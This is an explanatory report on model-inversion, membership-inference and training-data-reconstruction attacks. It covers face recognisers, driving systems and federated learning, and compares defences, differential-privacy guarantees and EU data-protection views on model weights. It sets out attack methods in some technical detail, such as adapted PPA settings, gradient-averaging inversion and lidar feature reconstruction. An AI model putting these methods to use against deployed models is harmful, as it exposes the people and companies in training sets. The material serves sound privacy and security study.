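The new settings also don't suit every attack. When Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI on FaceScrub, the settings raised attack accuracy against NegLS from 9% to 53%, but helped only slightly against the two RoLSS models and made the attack worse on the rest. Against MIDRE, IF-GMI without the new settings reached 77% accuracy, higher than any version of PPA. To estimate how much a model leaks, its owner has to try several attacks and treat the highest result as a minimum.

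### The same faces under a second evaluator

An adapted attack might score higher only because it fools the evaluation classifier more often. To check this, Smith and colleagues rescored every reconstruction with an adversarially trained evaluation classifier. In adversarial training, the engineer finds the tiny change to each training picture that most confuses the model, then trains the model to classify the changed picture correctly. Smith and colleagues also attacked target models trained this way. The table shows FaceScrub results for standard PPA and PPA with negative smoothing.

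| Target model | Attack | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Standard | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| No defence | Adapted | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| NegLS | Standard | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| NegLS | Adapted | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Trap-MID | Standard | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| Trap-MID | Adapted | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Strong adversarial training | Standard | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Strong adversarial training | Adapted | 63.2% | 94.2% |

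The adapted attack scores higher with both evaluators in every case. The FaceNet distance to the real person's photographs also fell sharply for NegLS and Trap-MID. The defences therefore probably do protect less well against the adapted attack, although all the evidence comes from neural networks rather than human judges.

The evaluators give different estimates of how much each model leaks. An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint patterns that people can't see, called non-robust features because a tiny change to the picture can destroy them. A standard evaluator may accept a reconstruction of the wrong face if it contains such patterns, which fits the false positives that Ho and colleagues found. An adversarially trained model relies more on visible structure, such as the shape of the eyes and jaw. Reconstructions from it may lack the faint patterns, so the standard evaluator can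 reject a good likeness.

The second evaluator's scores might also be inflated, because it shares its training method, and perhaps features, with the models it scores much higher. Measured by FaceNet, the undefended model's standard reconstructions are at a distance of 0.81 from the real photographs and the strongly adversarially trained model's are at 0.85, which suggests that the second model leaks slightly less. But FaceNet may miss the same things as the standard evaluator. Until people judge these faces, it is unclear whether adversarial training doubles the leak or hardly changes it.

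### Is privacy paid for in robustness?

In their 2026 paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Torp and colleagues propose that defences work by making a model rely more on non-robust features, which help to classify a face but not to reconstruct it. If so, protecting a model against inversion reduces its adversarial robustness, its ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input.

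In the October retest, an adversary could change each pixel by 0.0005 of the full brightness range, about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Under this attack, the undefended FaceScrub model still identified the person in 85% of photographs, while the model with TL-DMI identified none.

Torp and colleagues fitted an equation to 18 models, either undefended or protected by MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

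log(leakage / (1 − leakage)) = b₀ + b₁ × ordinary accuracy + b₂ × accuracy under changes of 0.0025 + b₃ × accuracy under changes of 0.0005 + b₄ × accuracy under changes of 0.00001

Leakage here is PPA's attack accuracy. The fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and its average error was about four percentage points. Once the equation included robustness, adding ordinary accuracy barely improved the fit. A one-point drop in leakage went with a 0.3-point loss of accuracy under the largest of the three changes and a 0.9-point loss under the smallest. For the middle one, the estimated loss was 5.4 points, but the confidence interval ran from 2.9 to 58.3, so the true loss is very uncertain.

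The researchers also tested the older explanation, that defences work by making a model depend less on its training pictures. BiDO's own measure of this dependence was no lower in a model with BiDO than in an undefended one. When they retuned BiDO so that the measure fell from about 74 to below 10 in the first three of four layers, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. So whatever protection BiDO gives must come from something else.

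Torp and colleagues excluded defences that disturb gradients, because they expected the pattern to fail there, and at first it did. Smith and colleagues applied the published equation to 32 further models, with five other defences, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, a common technique that trains on blends of two pictures. The pseudo-R² fell to 0.317. They then refitted the equation to 16 models with the original three defences or none, and used it to predict leakage from the 32 others:

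| Attack | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Strongest version | 0.655 | 0.740 |

Better measurement therefore makes the relationship look more general, but most of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the equation. The two measurement changes together added only 0.14. The typical error was still about 16 percentage points, too large to tell a fairly private model from a rather leaky one. The 32 models also aren't independent tests, since they come from eight training methods, each used on two face collections and two network designs.

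A correlation can't show that low robustness causes privacy, because a defence might produce both by separate routes, so Torp and colleagues ran an experiment with the ninth defence, anti-adversarial training. If a tiny change to a photograph of Anna makes the model answer "Ben", adversarial training would teach it to answer "Anna" anyway, whereas anti-adversarial training teaches it to answer "Ben", which rewards reliance on the invisible change. The researchers trained ten networks and chose half at random for this treatment, and average attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. In the October retest, a model trained this way still named 94% of ordinary FaceScrub photographs correctly, and the adapted attacks did no better than the standard one, at 6%. But changes of 0.00001 of the brightness range cut the model's accuracy to 12%.

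This is good evidence that training for non-robust features can defeat these attacks. It doesn't show that MID or TL-DMI works the same way, that every private model must be fragile, or that the faces are gone from the weights. This model's gradients hardly line up with realistic changes to a face (an alignment score of 0.02). Trap-MID scored even lower, and a new loss and a larger step still broke it. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence could reduce leakage without losing robustness.

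Robustness was still a better predictor than alignment. Alignment scores predicted almost nothing about the 32 further models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085. One likely reason is that alignment depends on the path a particular attack takes, whereas robustness can be measured without running an inversion attack.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The defences so far rest on experiments, and a better attack can overturn an experiment. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented. It compares two training runs, one with a certain record and one without it. Training is random, so each run could produce many different models. For every possible outcome, the guarantee requires

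probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two swapped. Many systems use a slightly weaker version, which allows the limit to fail with a tiny probability δ.

If an insurer using the model had a 1% chance of refusing a patient cover when her record was left out of the training set, including it could raise that chance to at most 2.7% with ε = 1, because e^ε is then about 2.7. The guarantee also limits membership inference. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, cite a limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) on an attacker's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 this is 0.46, so an attacker who starts with even odds guesses correctly at most 73% of the time. That maximum rises to 88% with ε = 2 and to over 99.9% with ε = 8, where the limit is of no practical use.

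Engineers usually achieve this by clipping and adding noise during training. At each step, they compute a separate gradient for every example in a small random batch and shorten any gradient longer than a set length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). They add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the result to adjust the weights:

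change in weights = −(learning rate / batch size) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee a little, so ε grows during training.

### How much of a record could an attacker rebuild?

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference, so a setting that fails to hide membership may still protect a record's contents. Guo and colleagues prove a limit for a single number:

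average squared error ≥ range² / (4 × (e^ε − 1))

For a value between 0 and 100, such as an age, the typical error is at least 38 with ε = 1 and almost 20 with ε = 2. With ε = 8 it can be less than 1.

The proof is correct, but in this form it covers only unbiased attackers, whose guesses average out to the true value over many training runs. Attackers with a prior are biased. Someone who knows only that a patient attends a geriatric clinic would guess an age of about 80 and often come close. An image generator also gives an attacker a prior. Torp and colleagues' experiment with deleted pixels is an extreme case, because PPA's generator filled in pixels that the model never received, which an unbiased attacker can't do.

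Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, remove this restriction. Their attacker knows every other training record and the distribution the records come from, and sees the weights after every training step. The result is a ratio:

attacker's error / error of the best guess without the model

A ratio of 1 means that the model does not help the attacker. The researchers calculate the smallest possible error from how uncertain the record was initially and how many bits training could reveal about it. With ε = 8, the ratio was at least 0.68 on each of four image collections. On CelebA with ε = 16, it was at least 0.51, so no attacker could remove more than about half of the error.

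Accuracy also fell only slightly. The CelebA model with ε = 16 was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the model without privacy. Its task was evidently easier than naming 1,000 celebrities, at which Smith and colleagues' undefended CelebA model was only 85% accurate, so the result doesn't show that face recognition can be made private with so little loss of accuracy. Bourne and Allison, following an earlier guide, also classify the protection at an ε of 16 as weak. Strong protection requires an ε of at most 1, and the tier between 1 and 10 is based on common practice and tests with known attacks.

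Their limit is an average over records, and an attacker could still rebuild some records much more accurately. Guo and colleagues estimated the leak for each training picture separately and found large differences. In a private model trained on CIFAR-10, the most exposed pictures were hard even for people to classify, while the least exposed were typical of their class. Feldman's account of memorisation would predict this pattern.

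### Protecting a photograph, a person or a collection

Differential privacy usually protects individual records, and in a face collection each record is one photograph. If the training set contains 30 photographs of Anna, the guarantee does little to hide what they have in common. Tests with GMI showed the same weakness for handwritten digits.

Each photograph removed multiplies the limit by e^ε, so the guarantee weakens quickly. With ε = 1 for one photograph, removing all 30 multiplies the limit by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which amounts to no protection for Anna as a person.

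An engineer can instead define the protected unit as everything that belongs to one person. The two training runs then differ in all of Anna's photographs, and clipping has to limit their combined gradient. This reduces accuracy more, because 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people now count as 1,000 units, and the same noise is up to 30 times larger relative to what the model can learn from them. Engineers must also know which records belong to the same person. For graphs, Zhou and colleagues describe guarantees that protect a single link, a node or an entire graph.

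Protecting whole people suits a model whose classes aren't people, such as one that detects smiles or diagnoses a disease, but it conflicts with the purpose of a face recogniser. A recogniser with 1,000 names that was trained without photographs of Anna would label a new picture of her correctly about one time in a thousand, by luck. If ε is 1 for all of Anna's data together, adding her photographs to the training set can raise this to at most 2.7 times in a thousand. A model that recognises her reliably therefore can't also give her this protection, whatever the training method.

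An owner who wants to keep a collection secret as a whole faces the same conflict, because the patterns that many records share stay hidden only if the model learns almost nothing from those records.

### Limits on outputs and queries

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can limit what outsiders see by rounding the confidence scores, returning only a name, adding noise that leaves the top answer unchanged, or capping queries. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack would take 10 to 16 days per face, though an attacker with several accounts could go faster.

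*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides the signal that attack depends on. For every query, the service adds different random noise to many copies of the picture and returns a label based on the model's answers to all of them. Small changes to the picture then rarely change the label, so the attacker can't tell which way to change it. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%. With a weaker setting that allowed 21% success, the model kept 98.4% accuracy, whereas training with clipping and noise reduced accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection.

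The formal guarantee in this work is that an observer can't distinguish a submitted picture from its close neighbours. It doesn't cover the training data, whose protection was shown only in experiments against one attack. An attacker might recover some of the signal by making larger changes to the picture. Jin and colleagues also found that their method doesn't stop an attacker from using queries to train a copy of the model, and the attacker could then search the copy's weights.

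Robustness helps privacy here but harms it in the work of Torp and colleagues. The effect depends on what the attacker can see. Averaging makes the service's answers stable, which hides the boundaries between names from an attacker who sees only those answers. If the attacker has the weights, a robust model's gradients may follow the visible shape of a face.

Rounding, averaging and query caps stop working once the weights are released, because the company's server applies them and an attacker with a copy of the model can leave them out. A model on customers' devices or a download site has only whatever protection training built into its weights, and the owner can't strengthen that protection in copies other people already have.

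## What an automaker's training set stands to lose

An automaker that sells driver-assistance or self-driving software puts a copy of its models in every car, but it usually keeps the training data private. Some of that data took years of driving to collect, so the company may worry that a competitor could buy one car and rebuild the training set from the model inside. This could happen only if the competitor can access the weights, the weights contain the data, a known method can recover it, and the result is worth more than what the competitor could get by easier means.

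### What the data contain

*Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) traces a car's data to its surroundings, its cabin and its radio links. Cameras film the road, and lidar measures distances with laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of points marking the surfaces around the car. Inside, satellite positioning and motion sensors record the car's journeys, while screens and phone connections collect destinations and route preferences. Some systems also monitor the driver's eye movements or heart rate. Radio links add the state of traffic lights, the positions of other cars, and detailed maps of lanes and road rules.

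Most of these recordings need labels before engineers can train on them. For a detector, someone has to mark every pedestrian, car and cyclist in each picture. For a planner, which decides how to drive, the label can be what a human driver did. In *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022) write this kind of training set as (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where s is the sensors' record of the surroundings and a is the driver's action at that moment.

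Rare events are the hardest part of the training set to replace. A competitor can film ordinary traffic in an afternoon, but might drive for years before one of its cameras records a mattress falling off a lorry.

Xie and colleagues divide the privacy risks into three levels. The individual level covers owners, passengers and passers-by, whose trips to a psychiatrist or a place of worship may reveal their health or religion. The population level covers what many cars' data reveal together, such as the layout of a city and its sensitive sites. The proprietary level covers the company's secrets, but their examples are the hardware and the model's architecture and parameters. A training set valued as a business asset doesn't quite fit any of these levels. It needs separate treatment because a thief can copy a model without getting any of its data.

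The training data may not belong to the automaker. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, describes how the supplier Mobileye collects road data from millions of sensors built into privately owned cars. An automaker that buys a supplier's system may be selling a model trained on data it has never held.

### Getting at the weights

A car has to drive safely where there is no phone signal, so its most important models run on board. Its owner therefore possesses the weights but may not be able to read them. In *Play the Imitation Game*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu publishes much of Apollo's code, but not the source code of the localisation module, which works out the car's position. The researchers tried to recover the module's secret parameters from the compiled files and failed. They add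 that vulnerabilities that would let someone take over a car's computer are rare and that companies can patch them quickly.

The TaskMaster attack infers the secret parameters of a car's Kalman filter from the car's behaviour. The filter is a set of equations that combines satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors into one estimate of the car's position. The equations are public, but the filter also relies on four secret tables of numbers that describe how much noise to expect from each source, and so how much weight to give it. TaskMaster runs its own filter on the same sensor readings, measures how far its results differ from the target's, and adjusts the tables by gradient descent. With 25 seconds of recorded data, the copy matched the target to within centimetres. A developer of Baidu's filter told the researchers that a specialised team had needed more than six months to tune it.

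This would save a competitor a lot of work, but the attack recovers only the settings, which are four tables of noise levels. The tables can't contain the drives the engineers used to choose those levels.

Queries can also be enough to copy a neural network. In *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars*, Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues (2021) gave a pedestrian detector synthetic pictures and trained a copy on its outputs. The copy scored 85.7% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 96.1% for the original. They also copied a recogniser for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Using only random square blobs as queries, they produced a copy that had the right sign among its top five predictions 91.7% of the time. Adding noisy versions of a small sample of the original pictures raised this to 94.5%.

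Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure when there are only 43 classes. The researchers, who work for the car-parts supplier Bosch, were also developing a commercial product against this kind of theft. Even so, the experiment shows that someone can copy much of what a model does without having its training set.

A copy of a model is less useful than the original for recovering the training data. An attacker can compute gradients through the copy and search for class representatives, but Haim and colleagues' attack won't recover the original pictures from it. That attack solves for the pictures a model was trained on, and the copy was trained on the attacker's own queries.

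A well-funded competitor could still get the original weights by breaking a car's protections or through a supplier's employee. Some developers also publish trained driving networks. Access to the weights is therefore the most plausible part of the claim.

### How much the weights could hold

Suppose that a model has one billion weights of 16 bits each, which take up 2 gigabytes, and that the company's driving logs take up 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. Then

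largest share of the logs that the weights could store verbatim = 2 / 2,000,000 = one part in a million

If the logs were all video at 10 megabits per second, they would amount to about 51 years of footage, and the weights could hold less than half an hour of it. Even that assumes every bit of the weights could store footage, but the weights must also encode how to drive. A model with ten times as many weights could hold about four and a half hours.

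These figures are illustrative, and the true share could be larger. Logs are very repetitive, since a car waiting at a red light records almost the same picture for a minute, and engineers usually train on a selection. If they chose 20 terabytes, the limit would be one part in 10,000.

A prior also changes the count, because an attacker who has an image generator needs the weights to contain only enough information to choose a picture from those the generator can produce. PPA's face generator makes each face from a code of 512 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a code takes up 1,024 bytes, while an uncompressed picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes up about 3.1 million. Two gigabytes could hold about 640 such pictures, or nearly two million codes. But the generator would fill in whatever the codes left out with invented detail. In a road scene, the parts left out could include the details that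 made the recording worth keeping, such as a half-hidden cyclist or the exact distance to the van in front.

The limit also doesn't indicate which recordings a model retains. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised less than 1% of the sequences in a book collection but nearly all of *1984*. Feldman's argument suggests that models trained on driving data are most likely to memorise rare events, and engineers often repeat these events during training so that the model doesn't ignore them. The footage that would cost the most to replace may therefore be the most exposed. However, a detector can memorise the right answer for a scene without retaining enough to rebuild the image.

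### Which vehicle models fit a known attack

Attacks such as KED-MI need classes whose members look alike. A system that recognises a delivery company's 200 drivers would meet this condition if it had one class per driver, and the attacks on face recognisers should work on it with few changes. But the attacker might struggle to find public images of faces taken from a similar angle and in similar light.

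An automaker's own product is less likely to work this way, because the company can't know its customers' faces in advance. The car would more likely turn a driver's face into a list of numbers and compare it with a list stored when the driver registered. An attack on that list would expose the car's owner but not anyone in the training set.

Models that identify who made a journey are a less obvious fit. Xie and colleagues describe networks that link trajectories, the recorded paths of journeys, to particular users. Each class is one person, so a class representative might be that person's usual route from home to work. The researchers warn that inverting vehicle models could reveal sensitive locations. But the inversion attacks they list worked on images or tables of data, and none targeted a model from a vehicle.

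A detector is a much poorer target for model inversion. Its "pedestrian" class covers millions of people of every height, in every kind of clothing, so searching for an image that scores highly as a pedestrian would at best produce a generic walking figure. That image would not identify anyone, and a competitor could get a better one by photographing people in the street.

A planner has no classes. An attacker could search for a scene that makes it brake hard, but a red light, a stopped lorry and a child in the road can all have that effect, so the output hardly narrows down the scene. The exact-image attack doesn't need classes, since Buzaglo and colleagues adapted it to models that output numbers. But their largest test involved 5,000 tiny images, and they recovered only some of them.

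Membership inference fits more of these models, because it doesn't depend on classes. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) applies it to four models that produce artificial journeys, two of which are diffusion models. For these two, the attacker adds random noise ε to a known journey and measures how well the network predicts that noise:

membership score = −average over several noise levels t of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

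Here xₜ is the noisy journey and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A high score suggests that the journey was in the training set. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a company trains a model on the journeys of drivers with a certain illness, so a successful test would reveal that a particular driver has it.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the test to models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The attacker tests both single steps and whole episodes, and an episode counts as part of the training set if at least a chosen fraction of its steps were in it. These are general models for robots, but a driving model could have the same inputs and outputs. An automaker might also use such a test to check whether a competitor had trained on recordings stolen from it.

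The models in cars may also be unusually exposed to membership inference. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, reports that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable to it, and that more robust models leak more. An automaker can't easily give up robustness for privacy, because a few stickers on a stop sign might then make a car ignore the sign.

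In all these tests the attacker must already have the record. Membership inference can confirm that a company trained on a certain drive, but it can't rebuild a drive the attacker has never seen.

### What generative driving models change

A world model generates video of what might happen next, given the current scene and a planned action. Engineers can use it to train a planner without driving on real roads. Because it outputs video, an attacker could search that output directly for copies of the training data, as with other generative models. The attacker might give the world model the opening frames of a clip, much as researchers give a language model the first 50 tokens of a passage. If engineers had repeated footage of a rare crash many times in training, the model might reproduce the rest of the clip.

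The best-known extraction results, however, come from general text and image models and mostly involve heavily repeated material. World models are also harder for an attacker to access than planners. A car doesn't have to generate video to drive, so the company can keep the world model on its own servers. It would lose this protection if it published the model or sold it as a simulator.

Vision-language driving models take camera images and text as input, and can explain a driving decision in words. They could repeat written training material, such as annotators' descriptions of crashes or transcripts of what drivers told a voice assistant. A model that outputs only text and driving commands could not reproduce its training video, though it might describe a scene it had memorised.

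### Lidar scans rebuilt from shared features

No one is publicly known to have recovered training data from an automaker's production model. The closest published experiment on vehicle data reconstructs what a car's sensors have just recorded, rather than its training data. *ConcreTizer* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs lidar scans from features, the numbers that pass between a neural network's layers. Cars might share features with a server to save computing power, or with other cars so that each can detect things outside its own view. An earlier study had failed to rebuild the scans and concluded from this that sharing features was safe.

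Kim and colleagues traced the earlier attack's failure to the empty parts of the scan. The software divides the scene into small boxes called voxels, most of which contain no points, and fills the empty ones with zeros. The attack predicted coordinates for every voxel and treated the zeros as real positions, so it produced a clump of points at the centre of the scan.

ConcreTizer instead decides whether each voxel was occupied, and if so puts a point in the middle of it. Its loss for a single voxel is

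−α (1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability that the attack gives to the right answer. The factor α balances occupied voxels against empty ones. The factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the weight of easy cases. With γ at 2, for example, it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.9. Without these factors, the huge number of empty voxels would swamp the few occupied ones. The network also spreads occupied voxels into their neighbours each time it shrinks the grid, so ConcreTizer reverses one of these stages at a time and clears the voxels it judges empty before continuing.

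The table shows results for the deepest features in one network, on the public driving datasets KITTI and Waymo. The match score runs from 0 to 1. The last two columns give standard object detectors' scores on the rebuilt scans as a share of their scores on the originals.

| Attack | Match, KITTI | Match, Waymo | Detection, KITTI | Detection, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting coordinates | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0% | 0% |
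| Adapted lidar generator | 0.82 | 0.88 | 69–77% | 25–42% |
| ConcreTizer | 0.92 | 0.93 | 75–87% | 63–76% |

The rebuilt scans contain usable shapes of cars and people. But an attacker needs a scan's features and the parameters of the network that produced them to rebuild it, and recovers nothing from the network's own training set. The attack would threaten a training set only if the company stored features instead of raw scans for later training and an attacker gained access to them.

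Simple defences harmed the detector more than they hindered the attack. When the researchers rotated the scans by one degree, one detector's score fell from 82 to 38, while the attack's restoration error rose by less than half. Keeping the network's parameters secret would stop the attack without harming the detector, but every car that produces the features needs a copy of the parameters.

### Cars that train together

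In federated learning, many cars or companies train a model together, each using its own recordings and sharing only its updates to the weights. Cao and colleagues describe it as a way for connected vehicles to share what they learn without sharing sensitive data. Gradient inversion is an attack that reconstructs the training data from an update.

Most earlier attacks on text required the central server's view of each participant's separate update. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences from the average. Everyone receives the weights before and after each round, so an attacker can calculate

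average gradient = (old weights − new weights) / learning rate

others' average gradient = (c × average gradient − attacker's own gradient) / (c − 1)

where c is the number of participants. In many language models, the row of weights that represents an input word receives a gradient only if the word appeared in the training text, so the non-zero rows reveal which words the others used. The attack then builds candidate sentences word by word, favouring words that fit both the gradient and normal language. To check a candidate, it computes the gradient that the sentence would have produced, and accepts the sentence only if this appears in the average at a consistent strength. Finally, it subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences, which makes fainter traces visible, and starts again.

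In one test, four participants contributed 32 film-review sentences each. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on its first pass and 100 after seven more passes that found new sentences. Across all the tests, it recovered up to 80% of sentences when the average contained up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. According to the paper's summary, every sentence the attack accepted was real, but in a test with sentences of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted ones were wrong.

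The tests used reviews, emails and medical texts, not vehicle data, and the full attack works only on one family of language models. The attack would be most relevant to a voice assistant that learns from what drivers say. Camera images may be at greater risk, because gradient inversion generally recovers pixels more easily than words.

Large fleets are harder to attack than small groups. Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered more than 40% with 512 short sentences in the average, but recovery fell towards zero as the number of tokens grew further. If 1,000 cars each contributed 32 sentences of 16 tokens, the average would contain 512,000 tokens, about 667 times the hidden dimension of the smallest model in the tests. A few automakers training a model together on small batches would be much closer to the conditions in which the attack worked.

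Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every noise level the researchers tried, but clipping the gradients had no effect. A later attack might tolerate some noise. Of the two experiments, only this one recovers other people's training data, and it does so during training, from the gradient updates. Someone who only buys the finished car doesn't have those updates, and the recordings that an automaker trains on centrally aren't used to compute them.

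### Would the result be worth having?

A competitor that wants a car that drives well can get one more directly by copying the model's behaviour than by reconstructing its training data. Lekkala and colleagues needed only queries and some computing time to make such a copy. The copy also includes part of what the original model learned from rare events, which a few reconstructed pictures of those events would not provide.

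Collecting new recordings has other advantages over reconstructing old ones. Real footage comes with exact timing, matching lidar and a record of how the car moved, and engineers can check its labels. A reconstructed frame would have none of these, and some of its details might be invented. A planner trained on frames that show a kerb in the wrong place could be dangerous. The competitor would also have to explain where the reconstructed frames came from, which could cause it trouble under trade-secret law.

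Some of the people and places in an automaker's training set can be at risk even when the set is almost impossible to rebuild. A stalker needs only one person's route, and a thief may need only to know when one house is empty. A model that generates realistic journeys might also reveal the busy roads around a military base without copying a single trip. Differential privacy for individual records would not hide those roads, because a model has to learn general traffic patterns to be useful.

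### How automotive data has spread in practice

An employee with access to a training set could copy the exact recordings and their labels, with no need to reconstruct them from the model. Xie and colleagues cite reports that Uber employees used the company's location data to stalk celebrities. They also cite a breach at Uber that affected 57 million riders and drivers. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving project, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had alleged in a lawsuit against Uber that he downloaded about 14,000 files, including lidar designs.

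Companies also send out drivers' data as part of their normal business. In September 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Consumer Reports published a study of what cars and their phone apps transmit. Consumer Reports' *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds* reports that the data includes locations and vehicle identification numbers, which are unique to each car. According to *Your car may be sharing data with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft* (Broderick, 2026), the researchers tested 21 vehicles and 30 apps and found that 28 of the apps passed data to an outside advertising or analytics firm. *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* (James, 2026) reports that 19 of the vehicles contacted at least one third party.

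An app can contact an outside company without identifying the driver. Smalley (2026), in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*, reports that seven of the 30 apps sent out at least one piece of identifying data, such as a name, email address or precise location. Four General Motors apps and those of Honda, Nissan and Lincoln sent identification numbers with locations or email addresses, which a data broker could easily use to link driving patterns to a person.

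The companies replied that drivers opt in to the sharing, and many said they bar some recipients from using or selling the data independently. Consumer Reports countered that drivers often consent without understanding the terms, and that some companies tell owners the car might stop working if they refuse. In May 2026, California authorities had fined General Motors more than $12 million and ordered it to stop giving driver data to data brokers and credit reporting agencies for five years.

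These transfers are a much more immediate risk to drivers than model inversion, because they require no attack and the data are exact. But they don't give a competitor the automaker's road footage, and they are easier to reverse. After Consumer Reports contacted Honda, the company told one of its analytics vendors to delete all the location data it had received. Deleting such data doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, though.

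## When a model counts as personal data or as a trade secret at risk

If someone can recover drivers' data from a model's weights, the model itself may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to keep or share personal data, and people can ask to see their data or have it erased. If the weights are personal data, these rules apply to every copy of the model.

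### The European test

The Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered no. It said regulators have to decide case by case, and set out a test for doing so.

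A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time, available technology and whatever else the attacker may know.

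The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. The recovered information also does not have to be correct, because the EDPB includes inaccurate personal data that an attacker infers statistically. A class representative of Anna can therefore be personal data even if it matches none of her photographs.

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but it lists evidence a company can offer, such as differential privacy, the ratio of training data to parameters, and tests against membership inference and model inversion. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. This caution seems right, since several defences that had looked strong failed once Smith and colleagues adapted the attack. A company that can't document its claim may also breach the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted any data.

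### A face recogniser and a road-sign classifier

Some models count as personal data without further testing because their purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training set. One of the EDPB's examples is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person. A face recogniser that names 1,000 people arguably also counts, because its weights link each person's face to a name, but the EDPB doesn't discuss this case.

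A public face recogniser would probably fail the general test too. An attacker who has the weights needs only minutes per person to run PPA. Its success rate on one recogniser was 28% even under Ho and colleagues' stricter judge, which is hardly insignificant. Replacing the names with numbers might not help much, because an attacker could try to match the faces to photographs online. The company would have a better case if the recogniser ran only on its own server, with strict limits on queries. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

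A road-sign classifier is much easier to defend as anonymous. Its class representatives are generic signs, and if engineers cropped every picture to the sign before training, the training set probably contains no personal data, in which case the EDPB's test would not apply. Uncropped pictures may show pedestrians, number plates or front doors, so the company would need evidence that nobody can recover them. For a large network trained on many thousands of pictures, known attacks give little cause for concern. But a small classifier trained on top of a public network with 100 street photographs would resemble the models from which Oz and colleagues recovered recognisable training pictures.

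Whether a model contains personal data also matters to companies that buy it. If a supplier trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, regulators will look at whether the buyer made appropriate checks before using it. If the supplier made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect the buyer.

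### The argument that weights hold no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The commissioner's example is the name Mia Müller. A language model splits it into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and stores numbers describing how such fragments relate to one another. No fragment refers to Mia, so the commissioner concludes that the model contains no information relating to her.

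If an attack gets the model to output a person's details, the match may be a coincidence. Checking it requires expertise and access to the training data, and the commissioner considers that effort disproportionate and possibly illegal. On this view, people can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not changes to the model, and a company is allowed to use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

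The argument about fragments would also rule out text files as personal data, since they too consist of small units that refer to nobody. But a text file can be personal data, because anyone can read the units in order. A model's weights also preserve the order of some passages. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reproduced a whole book from its first few words. The argument also applies only to language models, since a face recogniser doesn't use tokens and has an output reserved for Anna. The argument about effort is better, because an attacker without the training data often can't tell a real detail from an invented one. But effort varies from model to model, which is a reason to judge each model separately, as the EDPB requires.

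Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data*, from a Swiss law firm, takes a middle position. It treats a model as containing only the personal data it has memorised, which a user can retrieve only with the right prompt. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application.

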